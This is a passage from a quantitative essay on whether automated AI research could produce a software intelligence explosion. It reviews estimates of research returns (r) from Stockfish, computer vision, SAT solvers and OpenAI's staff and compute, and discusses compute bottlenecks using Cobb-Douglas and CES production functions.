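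Ord proves more generally that a quantity that improves in steps can reach infinity in finite time only if the steps get shorter fast enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, for example, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Because they then run twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year and the one after takes half a year. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, at which point the model reaches a singularity.

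In Eth and Davidson's example, if software improvements made training 30 times as efficient, a company could train a system with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Ord accepts that generation times could fall considerably this way but thinks it very unlikely that they could approach zero. Some improvement loops are already short, such as rewriting the program through which an AI system uses its tools, but he expects the gains from them to run out quickly if nothing else about the system improves. If generation time reached a minimum and each generation improved the software by the same proportion, growth would become exponential, though still very fast.

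Whether an infinity is physically possible also depends on which quantity a model tracks. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. As the system approaches perfect reliability, this time goes to infinity, but the share of tasks it completes correctly only rises to 100%. A forecast in which some measure of AI capability becomes infinite may therefore describe only a system that has stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

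## Estimating the returns from data

To estimate r, an analyst must choose a series that measures the technology's improvement, a series that measures the research behind it, and a statistical method to relate them. Any of these choices can change the estimate by a factor of two or more, which is often enough to move it across the threshold of 1.

### Choosing the two series

Researchers cannot observe software efficiency directly, so they estimate it. Some fix a test and a passing score, then record how the computing needed to reach that score falls over time. Others fit a statistical model that predicts performance from resources such as computing and data, and attribute the remaining improvement to software. Erdil and colleagues consider neither approach fully satisfactory. A single efficiency figure averages over differences between problems and tests, since a new algorithm may save far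 more computing on large problems than on small ones, and a narrow test may become easy while a broad one hardly gets easier.

Economists have the same difficulty with productivity, which they also infer from a model. Two published estimates of China's annual productivity growth between 1978 and 2004 are 3.6% and about zero. The first uses official real GDP figures, while the second uses a series that starts higher in 1978. With the same research input, the first estimate would give a positive r and the second an r of about zero.

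Researchers have used headcounts, authors, papers, patents and spending as the input series. Erdil and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, the data should reject the hypothesis that the chosen input has no effect on progress (λ = 0). They report that often no available measure meets this standard.

### Four estimators

The simplest estimator divides the average growth rate of A by the average growth rate of I. It needs only two numbers and gives r exactly in steady state. Outside steady state, its error has a predictable direction. Taking the logarithm of both sides of the Jones equation and differentiating with respect to time gives

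proportional change per year in A's growth rate = λ × growth rate of I − β × growth rate of A

If A's growth is slowing, the right-hand side is negative, so λ/β is smaller than the ratio of the growth rates and the estimate of r is too high. If A's growth is accelerating, the estimate is too low.

Log-linear regression uses the whole series instead of two averages. In logarithms, the Jones equation becomes

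log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β × log A + λ × log I + error

An ordinary regression can estimate all the unknowns in this equation. But A must rise in every interval, because a growth rate of zero or less has no logarithm. The intervals must also be short enough for I to stay roughly constant within each one. These requirements conflict in noisy data, since a series that rises over a decade may well fall in a particular year.

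Maximum likelihood adds random noise to the Jones equation and picks the exponents that make the observed series most probable. It can handle years of decline and sudden jumps. With plenty of data and a realistic noise model, it is the most accurate of the four methods.

The noise in the model, however, can be independent for each unit of research or shared by all research done at the same moment. Erdil and colleagues found that this choice substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r.

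Bayesian updating is used when there is very little data. The Jones equation has three unknowns (λ, β and θ), and each pair of successive values of A gives one equation, so an analyst needs at least four values of A even without noise. With fewer, the analyst can start from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknowns, and revise it using the data. Erdil and colleagues chose a vague prior that gave r a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5. They found that even a single observed growth rate narrows this range considerably. But one data point cannot show whether the equation fits, and the result remains sensitive to the prior.

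### Why steady growth identifies only r

When A and research input both grow at constant rates, an analyst can estimate only the ratio of λ to β, because the two terms on the right of the first equation above cancel for every pair with the same ratio. If A grows by 10% a year and research input by 20%, for example, λ = 1 and β = 2 fit the data as well as λ = 0.5 and β = 1, however many years the series covers. To estimate the exponents separately, the analyst needs periods when the growth of research input and A departs from this pattern, such as a hiring freeze.

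Real series fluctuate, so they contain some information about each exponent. Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the effective number of observations for estimating λ and β separately is the actual number multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between log A and log I. For the US productivity data, ρ is 0.974 and 1 − ρ² is about 0.05, so the 67 annual observations are equivalent to only about three.

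### US productivity

Erdil and colleagues re-analysed the US data that Bloom and colleagues assembled for 1948 to 2014. Research input is measured as spending on intellectual property divided by an estimate of researchers' wages, for which Bloom and colleagues used the average earnings of men with at least four years of higher education. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so the simple ratio of the two growth rates is 0.27.

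US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, which ruled out the log-linear regression. Maximum likelihood gave a λ of 1.33 and a β of 5.42, with large standard errors of 0.82 and 2.51, and an r of about 0.25. To measure the uncertainty in r, Erdil and colleagues refitted the model 100 times using the bootstrap, a resampling method. In six of the fits, λ was negative, which would mean extra research slows progress. In the other 94, the median r was 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06.

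A test of the hypothesis that research input has no effect gave a p-value of 0.13. If the hypothesis were true, evidence at least this strong against it would appear about 13% of the time, so it cannot be rejected at the usual 5% level. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of research influenced US productivity at all, which they think strengthens earlier criticism of Bloom and colleagues' input measures. But with the equivalent of three observations, the test could easily have missed even a large effect. An r of 0.25 is a reasonable estimate for someone who already believes that research drives productivity, but the data do little to establish that it does.

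### The chess engine Stockfish

The data for Stockfish are much better. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its playing strength and a daily count of the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They treated a gain of about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. In 2020, the engine's efficiency jumped when developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, so the fitted model allows for occasional upward jumps.

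Maximum likelihood gives a λ of 0.39 (standard error 0.08) and a β of 0.48 (standard error 0.07). The estimate of r is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. This is a little over one standard error below the threshold of 1, so it is consistent with returns on either side.

The number of tests rose and fell over the years instead of tracking the engine's efficiency, so the exponents can be estimated separately. Erdil and colleagues reject the hypothesis that testing has no effect (p = 0.004). They also fitted the model to the first 80% of the data, once with λ free to vary and once with λ fixed at zero, and used each version to predict the rest. The version with λ free assigned the later data about 16 times the probability that the other did, which they regard as only a slight advantage.

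The simple ratio would have badly overestimated r here. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the maximum likelihood estimate. The fitted exponents imply that the growth rate of efficiency should have been falling by about 17% a year (0.39 × 23% − 0.48 × 55%), and that in steady state, testing growth of 23% a year would support efficiency growth of only about 19%. Using the simple ratio assumes that rapid early progress can continue indefinitely, so an estimate for another young field could be too high for the same reason.

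Epoch AI gives Stockfish more weight than its other software cases because of the quality of the data. It treats the result as weak evidence against an explosion, provided that AI research resembles research on chess engines. Each Stockfish test requires computing as well as a developer's idea, so the estimate may partly reflect the returns to computing.

### Four fields with one growth rate each

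For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of software progress, so they used Bayesian updating. Two of the fields, computer vision and reinforcement learning, are part of AI. The others are SAT solvers, which determine whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming, a method for finding the best solution under a set of constraints. They measured research input as the number of different authors publishing in each field, using OpenAlex, a database of academic papers.

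| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Author growth per year implied by the ratio | Simple ratio | Bayesian median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 64% | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 46% | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8% | 4.17 | 3.54 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 7% | 1.51 | 1.08 |

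All four medians are above 1, but the 90% intervals are wide. The interval for computer vision runs from 0.82 to 2.42, and the one for linear programming from 0.25 to 3.10. Only the interval for SAT solvers, 1.28 to 6.90, lies entirely above 1.

The evidence for the SAT figure is weak, however. The number of authors grew at almost the same rate as in linear programming, so r is higher because the estimated rate of software progress is much faster. Erdil and colleagues derived that rate by combining a study's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. If the true doubling time for SAT software were four years, the simple ratio would be about 2.1.

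The separate exponents are even less certain. The median λ ranges from 1.26 for linear programming to 2.14 for SAT solvers, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. The 90% interval for SAT solvers runs from 0.39 to 11.3. As is usual when growth is steady, the data contain some information about r but very little about λ.

### From measured efficiency to AI software as a whole

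Eth and Davidson use the computer vision result as their main evidence on r, but they also consider other evidence on the speed of software progress. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. OpenAI's rougher figures for translation and game-playing systems imply doubling times between 25 days and 6 months.

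Epoch AI estimates that the training efficiency of language models doubles about every eight months. The price of running a model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, although part of that decline reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running efficiency, or a fourfold gain per year.

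Eth and Davidson also make a rough estimate for algorithms outside AI. Across many classes of algorithm, the median rate of improvement on large problems was 28% a year. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by around 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, a figure they treat with particular caution. For comparison, they cite Davidson's earlier estimates of about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems. They say both may be somewhat too high.

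Their best guess is that r for AI software is roughly 1 to 4. They reach this range by adjusting the measured efficiency figures upward. Training efficiency omits gains that multiply with it, such as better fine-tuning, and including these might as much as double r. Accounting for new capabilities might plausibly double it again.

An omitted source of progress doubles r only if it has grown as fast as the measured source and the input series already includes the research behind it. Eth and Davidson consider the factors of two plausible, but the data behind the figure of 1.4 cannot be used to test them. Eth and Davidson also lower their range to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of hardware.

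### Two input measures for language models

Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, part of Epoch AI's collection *AI software progress*. They used two measures of research input, and one gave an estimate above 1 while the other gave an estimate below 1.

Their first measure is the number of papers on language processing and deep learning. With the Bayesian method of Erdil and colleagues, this measure gave a central estimate above 1. That is higher than the estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning, though the intervals for the three fields overlap a good deal.

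The second measure combines OpenAI's research staff, L, with its computing, K, between 2022 and 2025. Ho and Whitfill assume that software has improved at a constant rate, which puts the Jones equation in steady state, so r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of the combined input. They use continuously compounded growth rates:

- OpenAI's computing grew at 1.3 a year (a 3.7-fold increase), judging by its spending.
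- Its staff grew at 0.85 a year (a 2.3-fold increase).
- The training efficiency of language models grew at 1.1 a year (a threefold increase).

To combine staff and computing, they need the percentage by which research input rises when computing rises by 1%. In a competitive market, this elasticity equals computing's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, which makes the share 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their company shares and a broader set of research costs, raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill take the average, 0.67, which leaves a weight of 0.33 for staff:

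growth rate of research input = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The exact weights make little difference to r, because staff and computing grew at fairly similar rates. With computing's share at 59%, r is 0.99, and at 75% it is 0.93. Leaving computing out matters more, because with staff as the only input, r would be 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3.

The estimate of r is so close to the threshold of 1 that small errors in the growth rates could move it across. With these inputs, r exceeds 1 if software efficiency improves by more than about 3.2 times a year, and Ho and Whitfill assume 3 times. Like the other estimates from past data, this estimate describes a period in which computing was growing quickly.

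### Which way the measurement errors point

Ideas from outside the measured field probably make the company-based estimate too low. OpenAI draws on academic research, which isn't counted in its own staff and computing. Ho and Whitfill think that both inputs have grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so a measure that included universities would grow more slowly and give a higher r. For example, if this broader input grew at 0.9 a year instead of 1.15, r would be about 1.2. But the correction could be small, because academic ideas may be less useful if nobody has shown that they work in very large systems.

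Counts of papers have a similar gap. Most language models use residual connections, links that let information bypass some layers of a network, and this idea owes much to work in computer vision. A count of language-processing papers leaves that work out, but adding every vision paper would include many that have nothing to do with language models.

The number of papers is also an imperfect measure of effort within a field. It leaves out the many people who train models without publishing. If their work has grown faster than the number of papers, the true r is lower than the estimate. But a rapidly growing field may attract less productive researchers, so effective effort could have grown more slowly than the number of papers, which would make the true r higher. Using spending to measure effort also tends to make the estimate too low, because a larger budget drives up wages and buys less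 than a proportional increase in research.

An input measure that has little to do with actual research effort pushes regression and maximum likelihood estimates of λ towards zero, because progress appears insensitive to the input. A change in patent law, for instance, can alter the number of patents without any change in research.

Assuming constant software progress could bias the estimate in either direction. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may have accelerated progress. If the growth rate of A was rising by 10% a year, a threefold annual gain would become a 3.4-fold gain a year later. With β = 0.5 and the growth rates above, the first equation in this section would then give an r of 1.13 instead of 0.96. If the growth rate was falling by 10% a year, r would be 0.78.

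Estimates of λ can also be biased if developers adjust their research effort to the progress they expect or see. If they add effort when they expect easy gains, effort and progress will rise together even if the extra work achieves little, and the estimate will be too high. If they add effort when progress stalls, the estimate will be too low. Erdil and colleagues warn that this problem could overturn their finding that testing affects Stockfish's progress.

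The standard remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects progress only by changing the amount of research. Erdil and colleagues could not find a suitable one. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead, such as assigning computing budgets to researchers at random and comparing how much software progress they make.

### Newer estimates of software progress

The rate of software progress is the numerator of r, and recent estimates of it vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho reviewed estimates for pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training a language model, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess for all of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, and he considers the threefold figure behind earlier estimates of r too conservative.

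The table shows how r changes with the rate of software progress if research input grows at 1.15 a year, as in the company-based estimate.

| Efficiency gain per year | Source of the rate | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Ho's interval | 0.6 |
| 3 times | Ho and Whitfill | 0.96 |
| 4 times | Eth and Davidson | 1.2 |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess | 2.0 |
| 50 times | High end of Ho's interval | 3.4 |

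These rates come from records of existing AI systems, and researchers often have to guess how much computing a company used. Many of the estimates also assume that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make one of the estimates too high by up to a factor of nine, or substantially too low. Companies may also tune their systems to perform well on standard tests, which would exaggerate progress. Most of the estimates leave out much of the progress in later stages of training, which understates it.

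A faster measured rate does not necessarily mean that research has been more productive, because the same innovations can yield larger gains at larger training budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with a training budget of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times that budget. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the advantage is more than 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from two innovations, the transformer itself and the Chinchilla finding about how to balance model size against training data.

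A company that trains larger models can therefore record rising software efficiency without discovering anything new. The total gain in the study is 2.23 times a year, which would give an r of about 0.7 with the same inputs. Excluding gains from larger training runs would lower r further. But the study extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond its experiments, and it does not measure gains from better data or later stages of training.

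Better data may account for much of the remaining progress. Companies now filter their training data heavily, generate synthetic examples and train small models to imitate larger ones. DistilBERT, an early example of such imitation, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Ho thinks better data explains recent progress more convincingly than larger training runs, because capabilities have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

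If so, spending on data belongs in the research input, and neither of Ho and Whitfill's measures includes it. The data supplier Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. If spending on data has grown faster than staff and computing, the values of r in the table above are too high, although the higher estimates of software progress would still raise r above 0.96.

### Published values of r

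All values below are estimates of λ/β from past research. Comparing an estimate with the threshold of 1 requires the coupling exponent that matches its measure of A. Ranges are 90% intervals unless the table gives a standard error (SE).

| Case and source | What A measures | What I measures | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, Bloom and colleagues | Productivity | Research spending divided by wages | 0.32 | – |
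| US economy, Erdil and colleagues | Productivity | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 | SE 0.06, if λ is above zero |
| Computer chips, Bloom and colleagues | Transistors per chip | Effective number of researchers | 5 | – |
| Computing hardware, cited by Eth and Davidson | Computing per dollar | Cumulative research spending | 7 | Possibly too high |
| Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues | Computing time saved at equal playing strength | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | SE 0.15 |
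| Computer vision, Erdil and colleagues | Training efficiency | Publishing authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, Erdil and colleagues | Efficiency in the use of training data | Publishing authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues | Solving efficiency | Publishing authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, Erdil and colleagues | Solving efficiency | Publishing authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
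| Algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson | Efficiency on large problems | US programming jobs and computer science degrees | About 4 | Very rough |
| AI software, Eth and Davidson | Efficiency and capabilities together | Cumulative research effort | 1 to 4 | Best-guess range |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | Training efficiency | Papers | Above 1 | Wide |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | Training efficiency | OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 | 0.6 to 3.4 for annual gains of 2 to 50 times |

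## Adding compute as a second research input

AI research requires experiments as well as researchers. Researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a change to a training method will improve a language model, so they train models with and without the change and compare the results. Every test uses compute. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the other 90% into experimental work.

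A million AI researchers with a fixed stock of hardware might therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers this the best objection to such an explosion. AI researchers could design better experiments, but eventually they would be learning all they could from each one. Ideas would still get harder to find, so each new one would take more experiments than the last, and progress would slow.

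To put the objection into the Jones equation, replace research input I with a function F(L, K) of cognitive labour L and experimental compute K:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × F(L, K)^λ

We assume that doubling both labour (L) and compute (K) doubles F. Once AI systems do all the research, L rises in proportion to A while K stays fixed. Whether progress accelerates then depends on how much F rises when only L grows.

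### Cobb-Douglas: labour counts for less

The simplest choice for F is the Cobb-Douglas function:

F = L^(1−ε) × K^ε

Here ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of research input with respect to experimental compute. If L is proportional to A and K is fixed, F is proportional to A^(1−ε), and the growth rate of A is proportional to

A^((1−ε)λ − β)

Progress accelerates if (1−ε)λ is greater than β, which is the same as

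(1−ε) × r > 1, where r = λ/β

Under this function, adding labour always increases research input, but each doubling of labour multiplies that input by only 2^(1−ε).

Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's spending to put ε at about two thirds, which cuts r to a third of its previous value. Their estimate of r for language models, based on counts of papers, is 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, according to a comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Dividing by three gives 0.63, with a range of 0.36 to 1.07, which moves the range from entirely above the threshold to almost entirely below it.

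The result is sensitive to ε. Davidson and Houlden's discounted r of 1.2 assumes equal weights for labour and compute (ε = 1/2). If ε were 2/3, r would be 0.8. OpenAI's budget shows how much each input matters at the current mix of staff and chips, but applying the same weights to a company with a thousand times as much labour requires the Cobb-Douglas assumption.

### Constant elasticity of substitution: a ceiling on research

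A more general function lets the weights change as one input becomes scarce:

F = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. Economists call this the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function. As σ approaches 1, ρ approaches 0 and the function becomes Cobb-Douglas with ε = γ.

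If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows and F approaches a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ) × K. Davidson gives an example with equal weights and ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83). If L and K both start at 1, F also starts at 1, and its ceiling is 0.5^(−5) = 32. Davidson treats F as the pace of progress, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1, so even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. With λ = 0.6, the maximum would be 32^0.6, or 8-fold.

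The table shows F for this case and two others.

| Labour, relative to the start | F, ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | F, ρ = −0.2 | F, ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32 | 5.7 |

The last column roughly matches a σ of 0.7, which Oberfield and Raval estimated for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch AI cited that figure to argue that a software explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson says economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies maximum speeds of about 2 to 100 times today's.

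If F has a ceiling, growth in A can keep accelerating only if the idea-difficulty exponent β is negative. Once F stops rising, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β), which falls as A grows if β is positive. A negative β (equivalently, φ > 1) means that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive this condition in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and consider it fairly implausible, because a constant team of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion. If σ is above 1, F eventually grows in proportion to labour alone, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1.

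With σ below 1, progress can begin to slow long before F is near its ceiling. The growth rate of A rises only while the elasticity of F with respect to labour exceeds β/λ, which is 0.42 with Davidson and Houlden's values. With equal weights, this elasticity starts at 0.5 and falls as labour becomes abundant. It reaches 0.42 once labour has grown 5.4-fold if ρ = −0.2, and once labour has grown 2.3-fold if ρ = −0.4, which is consistent with Epoch AI's claim.

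Davidson is less concerned about ρ between −0.2 and 0, arguing that values in this range make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This understates ρ's effect on whether progress accelerates. Davidson and Houlden's values imply that once A and labour have each risen 1,000-fold, the growth rate is 41% above its starting level with ρ = 0, but 27% below it with ρ = −0.2.

### Estimating substitution at four AI companies

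Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their method assumes that a company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, the company shifts towards compute, and it shifts further if compute is a good replacement for labour. For the CES function, this implies

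log(K/L) = σ × log(wage / price of compute) + constant

A regression of compute per employee on relative prices therefore gives σ directly. Using 27 annual observations and a separate constant for each company, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If this estimate is right, labour and compute are good substitutes, and a shortage of compute would not prevent an explosion.

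Their other specification replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models:

E = x × research compute / training compute

The factor x accounts for learning from smaller experiments. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth the size of the largest model, x is 1,000. With training compute added as a control, the estimate of σ is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without more experiments.

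The two results differ because compute became cheaper relative to wages while large experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a rising share of their research budgets on compute as its price fell, which suggests that labour and compute are substitutes, since the share would have fallen if they were complements. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Spending a rising share on an input that is getting more expensive suggests that it is a complement.

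Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and methods.

| Version | σ, labour and compute | σ, labour and near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

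None of the estimates in the right-hand column is close to 1. Those in the left-hand column are less stable than the main estimate suggests. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it is compatible with σ above or below 1. The last estimate is below 1.

The data on research compute are the weakest part of the study. The news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year. A different constant ratio would not change either estimate of σ, but both could be wrong if the ratio varied over time. The assumption is a particular problem for the specification based on experiments, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant throughout the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

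The later figure of 90% experimental compute at OpenAI implies a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Different definitions of an experiment may explain some of the gap, but the discrepancy shows that outsiders know little about how companies use their chips.

The other series also involve guesswork. Headcounts include operations and product staff. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. The remaining wage figures come mostly from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company used each year.

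There is some evidence against the specification based on raw compute. If it were correct, controlling for training compute should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. This specification therefore has the more doubtful form, although it has the better data. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### If better software makes experiments cheaper

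Everything so far assumes that a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of experiments. Davidson replies that the true input is the number of experiments, and that better software increases it. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that capability, and twice as many AI researchers.

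Write L₀ and K₀ for the labour and experiments that the hardware supports when A = 1. If both grow in proportion to A, research input is

F(A × L₀, A × K₀) = A × F(L₀, K₀)

because doubling both inputs doubles F. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), as it was before compute entered the equation, and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. This holds for every value of σ, because neither input becomes scarce relative to the other.

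| Elasticity of substitution | Condition if experiments stay fixed | Condition if experiments grow with A |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | r > 1 |
| σ = 1 | (1−ε) × r > 1 | r > 1 |
| σ above 1 | r > 1 | r > 1 |

The reply removes the discount for compute, so Ho and Whitfill's estimate stays at 1.89. It does not raise an estimate that was below 1 before the discount, such as the 0.96 they obtained from OpenAI's staff and computing.

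If software makes each chip more useful for experiments, the effective price of compute has fallen faster than the rental price, which also affects estimates of σ. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 0.89 shows how much the treatment of prices can matter. But the effective quantity of compute has also grown faster than the measured quantity, so a correction for better software should apply to both sides of the regression.

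Suppose that wages relative to compute prices grow at 0.5 a year, continuously compounded, and compute per employee grows at 1.29, which gives a σ of 2.58. Adding software progress of 1.0 a year to the growth of relative prices alone would reduce σ to 1.29/1.5, or 0.86. Adding it to both growth rates gives 2.29/1.5, or 1.53. Correcting both rates brings σ closer to 1 but cannot push it below 1.

### If findings need testing near the frontier

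Better software does not allow more experiments if each finding needs a test that uses a fixed fraction of the compute in the largest training run. Suppose a company has as much research compute as it uses for its largest training run, and a convincing test takes 1% of that amount. It can run 100 tests. If its software becomes twice as efficient, each test can produce a more capable model, but so can the largest run. A convincing test therefore still takes 1% of the compute, and the company can still run only 100. It could run 200 only if tests at the old level of capability were still informative.

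The truth may lie between these cases. Let m be the number of times the supply of useful experiments doubles for each doubling of A. Tests at a fixed capability give m = 1, and tests at a fixed fraction of the largest run give m = 0. If σ is below 1 and m is between 0 and 1, experiments grow more slowly than labour and eventually limit research, so F becomes proportional to A^m. Progress then accelerates in the long run if

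m × r > 1

The value of m would have to exceed 0.53 with Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89, or 0.42 with Davidson and Houlden's λ/β of 2.4. There is little evidence on m, and Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger training runs increase the need for experimental compute.

A company could raise m by not making its largest models more capable. It would instead use each software improvement to train an equally capable model with less compute, and the compute needed for its experiments would fall at the same rate. The number of AI researchers could then grow rapidly, though they would not become more intelligent.

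Davidson gives two reasons to doubt that near-frontier experiments are essential. First, researchers might learn to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of a company's compute. In Whitfill and Wu's notation, x would then rise as the AI researchers improved, whereas a constant x, however large, leaves the condition for an explosion unchanged. Second, the largest training runs grew much faster over the past decade than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer experiments near the frontier. Davidson argues that this should have slowed algorithmic progress if such experiments were a bottleneck.

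Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, answers that what counts as a small experiment has changed. A test on dozens or hundreds of modern chips is small compared with a frontier training run but enormous by the standards of a few years ago. Such tests may be large enough to reveal improvements that appear only at scale. Davidson would then be right that researchers don't need constant frontier-scale runs, but they would still need a great deal of compute.

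The historical argument also depends on whether it counts experiments worldwide or per company. One reader of Davidson's essay pointed out that 500 experiments at a thousandth of a model's scale cost half as much as the model, whether the model costs $1 million or $100 million. A leading company whose research budget grew as fast as the cost of its models could therefore have kept running the same number of experiments. Davidson thinks companies expanded their largest runs faster than their total compute, but he is not confident.

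### Are factory estimates a guide to AI research?

Davidson also argues that economists' estimates of σ are too low for AI research. Those estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would increase labour by several orders of magnitude. This is an equally good reason to distrust a precise ceiling of 6-fold or 30-fold and to distrust Cobb-Douglas, since both require the same extrapolation.

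Longer-run studies tend to find that inputs substitute for each other more easily. Davidson cites a hypothesis by Jones that firms cannot use a sudden influx of workers well at first but later invent production methods that make good use of them, so that ρ is zero in the long run. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, but they might need experiments to find out which new methods work, and chip speed would limit how fast those experiments run. Even with ρ at zero, the Cobb-Douglas discount of 1−ε would remain if the number of experiments stayed fixed.

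Factory data also cover what happens when firms add workers, not when workers become smarter or think faster. Davidson reports a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best instead of its median employee. The median answer was sixfold, already above the maximum of 5.7 implied by ρ = −0.4. Eight guesses are weak evidence, and differences between people may not tell us much about superhuman researchers. If smarter researchers simply count as more labour in the CES function, the same maximum applies to them. They would exceed it only by learning more from each experiment.

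Davidson formed his view of the maximum speed-up by thinking through what abundant researchers could do and discussing it with people in the field. These researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software, whereas a washing machine factory offers few comparable opportunities. He finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible, which rules out ρ below −0.3, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He accepts that a sceptic could defend a lower maximum.

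He also suggests that AI could improve by several routes, such as better scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out tasks), and that only one of them needs to avoid the compute bottleneck. Another reader replied that research always depends heavily on the rate of experimentation, because researchers develop good judgement about what to try next by working with experiments at the frontier. On that view, the bottleneck would affect the alternative routes too.

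The history of AI provides a stronger argument against the factory estimates. A reader of the essay estimated that the compute available for experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labour by three or four. Suppose each input had an elasticity of 50% at the start and ρ was −0.4. A 10,000-fold rise in compute relative to labour would then have reduced compute's elasticity to about 2%, and a cost-minimising company would spend only about 2% of its research budget on compute, whereas OpenAI spends more than half.

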